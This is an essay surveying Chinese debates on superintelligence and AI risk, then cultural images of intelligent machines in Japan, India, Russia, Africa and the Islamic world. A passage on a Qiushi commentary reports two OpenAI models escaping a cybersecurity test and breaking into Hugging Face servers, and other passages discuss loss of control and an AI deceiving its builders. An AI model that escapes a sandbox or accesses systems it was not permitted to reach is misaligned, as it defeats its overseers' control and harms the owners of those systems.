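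Chinese academics have also begun to study superintelligence directly. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, criticises the common picture of AI as a ladder, with programmable computers on the bottom rungs, then machine learning and language models, and superintelligence at the top. On this picture, AI remains a tool throughout and only gets better. Yang (2025) argues in the journal *Social Sciences in China* that the ladder has breaks in it. AI changes from a tool into an agent, and a superintelligence would be a being that knows things in its own right. Yang and colleagues, in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), extended this work with contributors from other universities and from the institute that helps to write China's electronics standards. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

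Marxism offers another way to think about where AI is heading. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di writes that AI is moving humanity towards Marx's communist stage, in which abundance replaces scarcity. This vision is as hopeful as Kurzweil's, but Di also fears a society divided between people who control AI and people controlled by it.

### Companies

The writer Afra Wang describes a "faith gap" between the American and Chinese technology industries. In September 2025, she wrote that people in China constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), Wang writes that Silicon Valley treats technology as a force with its own direction, while Chinese technology culture is "fundamentally instrumentalist", meaning that people judge a technology by what they can do with it. Chinese founders ask whether a product will ship and make money. She found no Chinese equivalent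 of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades.

The anonymous engineer agreed with Wang. He could think of perhaps one person in the industry who was truly committed to AGI, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng. According to the engineer, Liang believes that AGI will have to be "sparse", like the brain, which uses very little energy. DeepSeek's models are sparse in that they activate only a small part of their network for each word. Yet the engineer himself reads LessWrong, an American forum where people have debated superintelligence for years, so the two cultures aren't completely separate.

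Wang's account contains another explanation for the practical tone. In 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. The authorities then stopped the stock market launch of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, and regulators restrained one technology company after another. Wang writes that many founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing in public, and big companies stopped describing grand futures. A foreign visitor who heard only talk of useful products might have mistaken this caution for a cultural trait.

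Wang wrote her essay because Alibaba had just broken that silence. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, devoted a major speech to superintelligence. AGI now seemed inevitable, he said, and it would be only a beginning. He described three stages:

1. AI learns from humans by studying the text they have written.
2. AI assists humans by using tools, writing software and acting in the world.
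3. AI surpasses humans by learning directly from real-world data and improving its own models.

In the third stage, Wu expected a "moment of singularity" at which people would feel history accelerate. He hardly mentioned danger. He said Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan over three years in computing for this future, so the speech also promoted its cloud business. American executives have similar motives, but people don't usually take this as proof that they are insincere.

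Thompson describes a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, in which Liang again appeared devoted to building AGI. Private remarks are better evidence of belief than a speech to customers, although a founder wants to impress investors too. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and that other companies have talked about recursive self-improvement on calls with investors. He calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take these ideas more seriously than most people believe.

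jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November the leaders of Chinese AI companies were openly discussing recursive self-improvement. Zhipu (Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that these companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's speech is a clear exception.

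These beliefs would affect how a company thinks about safety. A company that expects AI to become about as capable as a skilled employee will mainly worry about mistakes and misuse, while one that expects AI far beyond any human must also ask whether anyone could stop it. Chorzempa adds that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers. They assume that American companies will solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and that Chinese companies can build on the results.

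### Researchers

American AI companies mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing software and doing AI research. Qian found that many Chinese scientists expect something slower and more physical, and often describe AGI as the result of a loop between a machine and the world around it. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described this loop shortly before the company went public.

The developer first builds a "brain" that can handle language, images and other input. The brain includes a world model, which predicts what will happen in a physical situation, such as whether a cup will fall if a hand pushes it. The developer then gives the system a body, usually a robot. The robot repeatedly acts, compares the result with its prediction, and uses the difference to improve the model.

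The table shows how scientists and executives in Qian's account describe the way to AGI.

| Person | Organisation | View of the way to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Tsinghua University | AI interacts first with people through language, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical world |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Lab | Learning through a physical presence is the last stage |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | The key ability is interacting with people in the physical world |
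| Zhu Song-chun | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | AI should acquire values from human examples, and emotions are part of intelligence |
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner | AI needs a body to understand the physical world, but large models remain the core |
| Yan Junjie | MiniMax | AGI must handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | Three bets: mathematics and code, several kinds of input, and natural language |

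Not everyone in the table thinks AGI needs a body. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Zhipu focuses on coding agents. Qian finds a difference in emphasis, with few people in the table presenting coding alone as enough for AGI, whereas many in Silicon Valley do.

CSET found a related idea in Wuhan, where developers expected AGI to emerge from systems that learn from all kinds of human activity. They thought that using AI throughout a city would improve the AI, which would then be used for more tasks. They also preferred data from city life to internet data, which contains so much disinformation.

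#### Chips and factories

Qian's explanation is based more on resources than on Confucian thought. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips, so they are likely to lose the race to AGI if the quickest route is automated software research, which needs enormous computing power. If AGI instead requires experience of the physical world, China's factories and robot makers become an advantage, and the slower route gives Chinese companies more time to obtain better chips.

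Factories matter to this theory because a robot that practises folding shirts for an hour produces only an hour of experience. Collecting a thousand hours in a day takes a hundred robots working ten hours each, and a country that makes robots cheaply can keep adding more. Local governments in China have already paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise ordinary tasks, partly under human control.

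A shortage of chips explains Chinese companies' interest in robots better than tradition does. Google DeepMind also builds world models, so the approach doesn't depend on a Chinese view of mind and body. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation. Zhang Bo was studying AI with bodies in the 1980s, long before the United States restricted chip exports, and DeepSeek faces the same shortage but hasn't turned to robots. Qian thinks that scarce chips, government priorities and conviction developed together. If Chinese companies could get all the chips they wanted, it would become clearer how much of their interest in robots came from necessity.

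#### Self-improvement under other names

Qian also warns that foreigners may overlook Chinese work on self-improvement because the people doing it don't call it that. In September 2025, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai announced a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training. The laboratory said the system had discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. In February 2026, MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organization described this as recursive self-improvement, and the Shanghai laboratory presented its research as a contribution to the government's targets for the use of AI.

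Qian doesn't think these organisations were hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and presenting the work in the government's terms makes it easier to support. An analyst who searches only for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" will underestimate what Chinese laboratories are doing. Judging any country's progress by the most popular account of AI there has the same problem.

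### The Party and state media

The government's largest AI policy of recent years is called "AI+". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the plus sign stands for combining AI with other fields, such as manufacturing or scientific research. Sheehan thinks Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. When the policy came out in 2025, Sheehan noted that it didn't present AGI as the cause of these changes and put fairly little emphasis on the most advanced models.

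The Chinese government can support work on AGI without making it a slogan. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argued that foreigners who call the Party's approach purely practical overlook how the system works. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, then expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products.

Qian describes Beijing in 2026 as curious about AGI but not yet convinced, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. AGI appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in its summary, and the government's targets for the year still concerned practical uses of AI. But scientists who believe in AGI have gained access to the leadership. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed a Politburo session that Xi chaired. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive the physical and social world, act in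 it and adapt to it.

#### A dialogue in the *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026 the Communist Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said superintelligence was unlike any earlier technology. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, he said, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

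He opposed an arms race and called for an effective international institution to govern AI. He argued that a country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take cooperation. He thought it better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. *China Daily* later printed excerpts with a note that they did not necessarily represent its views.

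Although a leading Party newspaper published this warning in the dialogue, the leadership did not necessarily agree with it, since Zeng has also warned about these dangers on his own behalf. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

Other official publications took a very different view. In June, the Party theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao* carried an essay by Yang Jianlei (2026), who described AI in Marxist terms as a new instrument of production, not "digital life" or another mind. Yang listed panic about machines replacing people among the misunderstandings that could lead to bad strategy. Yang Jianlei holds that AI will always remain a tool, which the Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng doubts.

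#### Xi's speech in July

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. A commentary by China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), repeats the questions he asked the audience, including how people should get along with machines once they begin to think. It also says that AI should become a trusted tool for humanity. Xi asked countries to set up monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, and to keep AI safe and controllable.

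In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a discussion among specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi used the term 失控, "loss of control", in the speech. He had used it in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it about AI. Chinese policy had long required AI to be "controllable", which could refer to cybersecurity, a preference for domestic technology or political control, as in the content rules for chatbots. "Loss of control" sounds more like a reference to AI systems that stop obeying people.

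Arcesati doesn't think the speech proves that China's leaders fear misaligned AI. The day before the speech, a Party journal had published an essay that treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A society could lose that kind of control if people stopped making their own decisions, even if every machine did as it was told.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees a small but real change in how Chinese leaders talk about AI safety. Their speeches used to mention it near the end, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu connects this with the progress of Chinese models. When they were far behind, the dangers of the most advanced systems seemed remote. Now that they are close to the front, China has more to worry about and more to gain from looking responsible. Lu does not say which motive matters more.

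A week later, the website of *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary compares this to a student breaking out of the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. It uses Bostrom's paperclip example to explain that AI can do great harm without malice, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes human control completely. It also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

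Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. He also blamed the incident on America's market-led approach, which in his view neglects safety. His warning may be sincere, even if it is also useful against a rival.

#### Why the West worries more

In September 2026, prominent people in the American AI industry warned that AI was developing too fast and might destroy humanity. The Chinese response was mixed. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering". She thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A day earlier, the same newspaper had reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks the Americans described.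 The two reports are compatible, since a government may prepare for a danger while telling the public not to panic.

In *Beijing Youth Daily* on 21 September, the commentator Yu Yongjie (2026) argued that technology has never brought disaster by itself, and that people should fear those who control it. He wrote that companies in America use donations and lobbying to bend the government to their interests, so the public expects nobody to restrain them, while people in China trust the state to correct any force that harms the common good. Yu thought this might be the deeper reason why anxiety about AI runs "hot in the West and cold in the East".

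Surveys do find more optimism about AI in China, but Yu offers no evidence for his explanation of it. Rapidly rising living standards could also explain the optimism, as could a press that carries fewer frightening stories. A state-run newspaper could also hardly have published the conclusion that the public was calm because it lacked information. Still, like many Western critics, Yu distrusts the few companies in charge of the technology.

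Yu's argument leaves a gap on superintelligence. A strong state has an advantage in that it can stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, but a system that could deceive its builders might also deceive their government. Yu accepts that nobody can yet be certain whether AI will do evil, and that dismissing the anxiety as groundless would be careless.

### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

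On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan (2026). In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, the article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that there might even be major risks "threatening human survival".

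The idea is the same as Good's and Bostrom's, though the wording is slightly less definite. Chinese writers usually translate "intelligence explosion" as 智能爆炸, using the word for a bomb exploding. Qing Yuan wrote 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand as a looser "burst" of intelligence, as jacquesthibs notes. But the rest of Qing Yuan's sentence supports the stronger reading, because an ordinary burst of progress would hardly threaten human survival.

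The sentence comes at the end of a list of dangers that includes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the article is about other things. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries own 87% of large models, that international rules take years to negotiate, and that some countries use national security as an excuse to divide the world's technology. The article also contrasts Western ethics, which start from individual rights, with developing countries' greater concern for the common good and a fair chance to develop.

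#### A change of policy?

According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the sentence the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn what the leadership thinks. Before the November article, the *People's Daily* had published a scientist's warning in January, Xi had mentioned loss of control in July, and *Qiushi*'s website had called the risk real a week later. By November, the warning no longer came from a scientist or from a comment on one incident in America. One reading of this sequence is that the leadership has gradually accepted that superintelligence could be a danger to everyone.

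The article doesn't necessarily express the view of *Hongqi Wengao*, the Party journal that published it. A Party journal can discuss an idea without making it policy, and five months earlier this one had printed an essay that treated fear of machines replacing people as a misunderstanding. Qing Yuan doesn't attribute the warning to Xi. The passages that quote Xi are about opportunity, control and cooperation, and contain nothing about human extinction.

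The timing is also consistent with a diplomatic motive. Three days after the article appeared, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. A warning about a danger that no country can handle alone would have suited Xi if he wanted such an agreement. But *Qiushi* may have planned the article long before, and nothing published about the meeting connects it to the article.

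The article's proposals support the cautious reading more. Qing Yuan wants countries to monitor AI, set up early warnings and keep it under human control, but leave industry enough room to experiment. Because the great powers distrust one another, Qing Yuan suggests that they start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Preventing an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would have to come later, if at all.

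The November article is good evidence that Party publications are now allowed to describe AI as a possible threat to human survival, but weak evidence that the government will act on it. New obligations for companies would be a better sign. After Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's forum that she expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Such tests would reveal more about official thinking if they covered resistance to control as well as forbidden content.

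The two Party texts differ in what they recommend, and this may be the most important difference for Americans who say they can't slow down because China won't. In January, Zeng argued in the *People's Daily* for going more slowly. Qing Yuan described the same danger in a more authoritative journal in November, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

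## How are intelligent machines imagined in Japan, India, Russia, Africa and the Islamic world?

Chinese debates about superintelligence share many ideas with American ones. Much of the best-known writing on intelligent machines from Japan, India, Russia, Africa and the Middle East is about other questions, such as whether a machine can be a companion, who owns it, or what makes someone a person. Some authors attribute these differences to old religious traditions. Researchers have tested that explanation most thoroughly in Japan, with mixed results.

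### The Global AI Narratives project

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge ran the Global AI Narratives project from 2018 to 2022 to find out how different cultures see the risks and benefits of AI. The project was a response to earlier research, which had found that English-language stories about AI dwell on humanlike robots, feature few kinds of people and push public debate to extremes, according to *Global AI Narratives*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's record of its grant to the project. DeepMind, Google's AI company, also helped fund it.

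*Global AI Narratives*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a plan for ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside Britain and North America. The workshops were meant to include science fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers, writers and anthropologists. This is a good way to find stories that English speakers have never heard of, but it can't show how many people in a region share an idea or whether any engineer acts on it.

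The project led to a book, *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023), whose 25 chapters cover material from ancient philosophy to policy documents. Seven chapters cover East Asia, including Bing Song's on Chinese philosophy, while four cover Africa, the Middle East and South Asia combined. No chapter title mentions superintelligence or the singularity.

### Japanese robots with heart

Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, who study Japanese robot makers, wrote the book's chapter on robots "with heart". Their essay *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (White and Katsuno, 2022) discusses the same subject. It begins with LOVOT, a soft, furry robot on wheels that is about as heavy and warm as a human baby. LOVOT records how people treat it and gives the highest rank to whoever shows it the most affection.

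The Japanese word for mind, *kokoro*, also means heart. White and Katsuno think this is one reason Japanese engineers who read about artificial intelligence in the 1960s saw emotion as part of the task. Emotion seemed to require a body, so AI research in Japan often went together with building humanoid robots. In English, the term "artificial intelligence" drew attention to thinking, and American researchers turned to emotion later.

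Japan also developed a field called *kansei* engineering, which translates customers' feelings about a product into features of its design. Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University started it in 1970 under the name "emotional engineering". Some researchers in the field told White and Katsuno that Japanese technology is about heart and Western technology about reason.

The field's history doesn't support such a neat division. *Kansei* began as a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*. The emotional software of several well-known Japanese robots, including Pepper and Sony's robot dog Aibo, drew on the American psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere show six basic emotions with the same facial expressions. When some Japanese academics left *kansei* untranslated in English, colleagues worried that they were "self-Orientalising", or presenting their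 own country as the exotic East that foreigners expect.

None of this is about superintelligence. LOVOT's makers want people to love it, and a robot needs no more intelligence for that than a pet does. Japan's long-range plans are also mostly about people and robots living together. In *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford master's thesis, Gray (2026) writes that the government's Moonshot programme aims for robots that live and learn alongside people by 2050. Gray also describes a pavilion at Expo 2025 in which the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro imagined people and technology converging over the next thousand years. This resembles the version of the singularity in which people merge with their machines, but it would happen far more slowly than Kurzweil expects.

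### Does Shinto make Japanese people welcome robots?

In Shinto, Japan's oldest religion, spirits can inhabit objects such as stones and trees, and by the same reasoning a robot can have a spirit too. People who grow up with this idea supposedly draw no sharp line between humans and things, so humanlike machines don't disturb them and they welcome robots into their homes and workplaces. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Osamu Tezuka, who created the robot hero Astro Boy, making a similar claim about Buddhism: "Everything is fused together, and we accept robots easily."

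One difficulty is that only 10–15% of Japanese people call themselves religious, according to *Is Japan Religious?* (2020), although the country is full of shrines, temples and festivals. A tradition can influence people who don't profess it, but anyone who argues this still needs other evidence of the influence.

#### What people say about robots

If the claim is right, Japanese people should like robots more than others do. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reports how 467 people from seven countries answered a questionnaire of 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

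| Country | People | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Emotions in dealing with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

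Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese don't love robots as much as people believe and worry about robots' effect on society, especially the emotional side. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. Japan has the most negative score on emotions, but the scores are close, and only its difference from Germany was statistically significant. On the other two measures, Japan is among the less negative countries.

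These averages also depend on how the researchers found their participants. About half came from universities and half from online communities of Aibo fans, who liked robots more. Fans made up 60% of the Japanese group but only 38% of the German one. The study reports separate scores for the two sources, but the labels in that table don't fit the overall averages. They fit if the rows are read country by country and the two column headings are swapped. On this reading, Japanese participants from universities were more concerned about robots' influence on society, scoring 3.17 compared with 2.71 for the Chinese, 2.69 for the Dutch and 2.40 for the Americans. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) also found the Japanese more concerned about this than Chinese and Dutch participants.

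#### Quick associations

People may give the answer they think their society expects, and many Japanese see their country as friendly to robots. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, therefore added a test that is harder to fake. They asked 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University to sort words and silhouettes by pressing one of two keys.

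In one round, for example, robots and weapons share one key, while people and harmless objects share the other. In another round, robots share a key with harmless objects, and people share one with weapons. Someone who associates robots with weapons will sort faster when the two share a key. The score is based on the difference in speed, and zero means no difference in association.

Japanese men reported an average of 11.8 encounters with robots, such as reading about them, attending robot events or building one, compared with 7.0 for American men. The table compares only men because 95% of the Japanese participants were male.

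| Measure | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers robots (+3) or people (−3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Feels warm (+5) or cold (−5) towards robots | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Quick association of robots, rather than people, with pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Quick association of robots, rather than people, with weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 |

When asked directly, the Japanese participants were slightly more favourable to robots than the Americans were, but both groups clearly preferred people. Both groups also associated pleasant words more with people than with robots, and to the same degree. The Americans associated robots with weapons somewhat more strongly, perhaps because so much American robotics funding has gone into defence. MacDorman and colleagues caution that such associations may come from films or news and differ from what a person believes. The participants were also academics, who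 may not represent their countries.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) later found the same gap between what people say and their quick associations. In this study of 669 people, the Japanese expressed more positive attitudes than the Dutch when asked, but the study found no difference in their quick associations.

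#### Evidence for a religious influence

The most direct evidence for the Shinto claim comes from *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, a study of 3,781 people in Japan and the United States. Moral care for robots was higher in Japan, where more religious people cared more about robots than their compatriots did. In the United States, more religious people cared less. These comparisons within each country are better evidence than a difference between national averages, because the two countries differ in many ways besides religion. They still show only a correlation, though, and someone can object to cruelty towards a robot without wanting one at home.

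Family background seems to matter too. A study by Folk, Wu and Heine, summarised in New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025), found that students of East Asian descent expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students of European descent did. All were studying in Canada, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, so differences between countries' robot industries can't easily explain the result. But "East Asian" includes many people whose families never practised Shinto. The researchers linked the difference to how readily people attribute human qualities to technology.

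#### Jobs, ageing and engineers

Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States in 2000, a difference that can be explained without religion. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese companies tended to retrain workers whose jobs they automated, while American companies more often dismissed them. Japan kept its factories when other rich countries moved towards services. It trained many engineers, who then looked for new uses for their skills. Its government hoped that robots would care for old people, partly because it was reluctant to bring in foreign workers.

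These causes also apply outside Japan. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a review, reports that China is the largest market for industrial robots, followed by Japan, with South Korea fourth. Shinto can't explain the size of the Chinese or South Korean markets. The review names religion as one possible explanation of Asian attitudes, alongside history and exposure to robots.

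Japanese roboticists often mentioned Shinto to MacDorman and colleagues as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none of them admitted to believing that objects have spirits. People still gave Gray similar explanations in 2025. One of them, a retired man who lives with a LOVOT robot called Sakura, also credited Doraemon, a cartoon robot cat. He said he feels that Sakura has a heart but understands that a computer creates it.

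### India: self-reliance and Satyajit Ray's robots

Robert Geraci, who compared American books on AI with apocalyptic religion, later turned to India in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Americans often describe AI as a route to salvation or doom. Geraci examines how this story combines with older political ideas of national self-reliance in India, and asks what Indian traditions could add to it. He treats superintelligence largely as an idea imported from America. An Indian official concerned about self-reliance will ask whether the country can build its own models well before asking whether a model might escape control.

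It is also easy to invent a religious explanation for India's success in software. At the Hindu festival of Ayudha Puja, many people bless the tools of their trade, including office computers, and a visitor might conclude that Hinduism made Indians good at software. A large supply of English-speaking engineers who cost less than American ones is a much more likely reason for the industry's success, and the festival would probably look the same if the industry had failed.

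Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee's chapter in Cave and Dihal's book is about the intelligent machines in the science fiction of Satyajit Ray, the Bengali film director. Many of Ray's stories follow Professor Shonku, an eccentric inventor from a small Indian town. In one from the 1960s, Shonku builds a robot called Robu at home for a few hundred rupees and takes it to Germany. A rival scientist there turns out to be a robot that has imprisoned its own maker, and Robu saves Shonku from it. Much of the story's fun comes from a cheap Indian invention defeating an expensive European one.

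Ray came closer to superintelligence in "Compu", a story from the 1970s about a computer the size of a large football. An international team builds it in Japan to answer questions, but it begins to develop by itself and becomes interested in things nobody programmed into it. At the end it announces that it knows what comes after death, and falls apart. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, Compu goes beyond its makers' intentions, but it wants knowledge and takes nothing from anybody. These are one author's stories and don't represent Indian opinion in general.

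### Russia: Fedorov and the defeat of death

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian and a devout Orthodox Christian. He thought death was a problem for science to solve, and that the living had a duty to bring back everyone who had ever died. His followers published his writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. In them, humanity stops fighting wars and learns to control nature, beginning with the weather. Scientists then recover the particles of the dead and rebuild their bodies. The Earth is too small to hold everyone, so people settle other planets.

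This project became a foundation of Russian cosmism, a loose movement that saw space travel and immortality as humanity's future. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, studied in Fedorov's library as a young man, but historians disagree about how much Fedorov influenced him.

In Fedorov's plan, people use machines to defeat death and recreate the dead. He didn't write about superintelligence, but modern transhumanists such as Kurzweil and Moravec share his goal. There are also some direct links. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel borrowed the movement's name for *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), and in 2011 the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative to transfer human personalities into artificial bodies by 2045.

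Fedorov's ideas differ greatly from transhumanism, though. A transhumanist who pays to have his own body frozen wants to survive. Fedorov would have considered this selfish, because he thought children owed their lives to their parents and should give life back to them. His philosophy also seems a poor guide to what Russia's rulers want from AI. Vladimir Putin was talking about power when he told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

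Besides stories about power and immortality, Russian fiction has funny and friendly robots. Anton Pervushin's chapter in the Cambridge book divides the machines of Soviet science fiction into evil robots and funny ones. Its title, "Boys from a suitcase", alludes to Yevgeny Veltistov's 1964 children's novel, in which a robot boy called Elektronik runs away from his inventor, takes a schoolboy's place and wants to become human. Elektronik gave Soviet children a friendly robot hero, which shows that a culture can produce one without Shinto.

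### Africa: ownership and personhood

#### Algorithmic colonisation

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compares Western technology companies with colonial powers. Colonial governments ruled by force, while the companies gain influence by owning the digital systems that Africans depend on. Birhane argues that in both cases outsiders decide what a society's problems are and profit from the solutions.

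The argument rests on several kinds of evidence:

- **Knowledge.** In 2016, Facebook announced a map of where people live across most of Africa, which it made from satellite images and population data. It presented the map as humanitarian aid. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about Africans.
- **Unsuitable tools.** Mammograms are a standard way to detect breast cancer early in rich countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger and treatment is scarce, examination by hand may serve women better. Software designed around Western medicine could make similar mistakes.
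- **Dependence.** Nigeria imported 90% of its software, according to a source that Birhane quotes, and local programmers mostly wrote additions to foreign products.
- **Exclusion.** Kenya planned a biometric identity system that required documents which some minorities had long struggled to get. Without registration, they could have trouble finding a job or travelling.

The Kenyan case differs somewhat from the others because a national government was responsible for it. Another of Birhane's examples, facial recognition in Harare, involved Chinese technology. The evidence therefore supports a worry about powerful institutions in general better than a claim about the West alone. The comparison with colonialism is also disputable, since colonial rulers killed people and took their land, whereas most people choose to use Facebook. But the point about dependence holds without the comparison,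 because a country that runs its hospitals and banks on foreign software has a problem if the supplier raises its prices or leaves.

Birhane doesn't reject AI, or even AI from the West, and praises a Kenyan researcher's program that detects disease in cassava plants. The paper contains nothing about superintelligence, but its argument would apply even more strongly to a superintelligence owned by a few foreign companies. In *Data Flows and Colonial Regimes in Africa*, Ndaka, Avila-Acosta and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to the recommendation algorithms of online platforms, which they think are creating new digital societies in the region.

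#### Ubuntu

Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) is about what makes someone a person. In much of Western philosophy, the answer has been the ability to reason. Europeans used this answer to deny full personhood to people they considered less rational, as the history of intelligence testing also shows. Mhlambi draws instead on *ubuntu*, an ethical idea from southern Africa that a person is a person through other persons, meaning that people become fully human through their relationships.

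If Mhlambi is right, human worth doesn't come from reasoning, so reasoning better than any human wouldn't make a machine rank above humans. People could also judge an AI system by how it affects relationships. A lending program that scores each applicant alone and treats borrowers as sources of data may fail this test even if its predictions are accurate.

This answers the fear that people would lose their dignity beside a superintelligence, but not Bostrom's fear, because a machine can be dangerous whether or not anyone regards it as a person.

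#### The ogbanje

The Igbo people of Nigeria believe that an *ogbanje* is a spirit that is born as a human child, dies young and returns to the same mother again and again. "Artificial intelligence elsewhere", Rachel Adams's chapter in the Cambridge book, uses the ogbanje as its case study. An ogbanje is a nonhuman mind that looks human, but no engineer built it. The child troubles its family because they don't know whether it is loyal to them or to the spirits it came from, not because it is too clever.

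That is close to the question of whether an AI system really shares its users' aims. But nobody has shown that Nigerian engineers or officials think about AI in this way. The comparison can still help readers notice that "artificial intelligence" is only one way to picture a nonhuman mind.

### The Middle East and Islam

"AI oasis?", a chapter in the same book, covers the Middle East and North Africa. Kanta Dihal, Tomasz Hollanek and Stephen Cave of Cambridge wrote it with Nagla Rizk and Nadine Weheba, who work in Cairo. One chapter has to span very different places. The region has an old tradition of ingenious machines, such as the mechanical musicians that the engineer al-Jazari described in 1206. Gulf governments now use AI to advertise their plans for the future, as Saudi Arabia did in 2017 when it gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, while a young programmer in Cairo may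 be more concerned about finding work.

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, uses Islamic teaching to object to the picture of AGI as a powerful new species that might wipe out humanity. Islamic teaching about the end of the world includes two immensely powerful figures, the Mahdi, a just leader, and the Dajjal, a deceiver. According to Younas, believers see both as part of a plan that God guides and as tests of how people behave, rather than as uncontrollable threats. Younas suggests that people could likewise treat a powerful AI as an "other" to meet with humility, without dismissing the risks.

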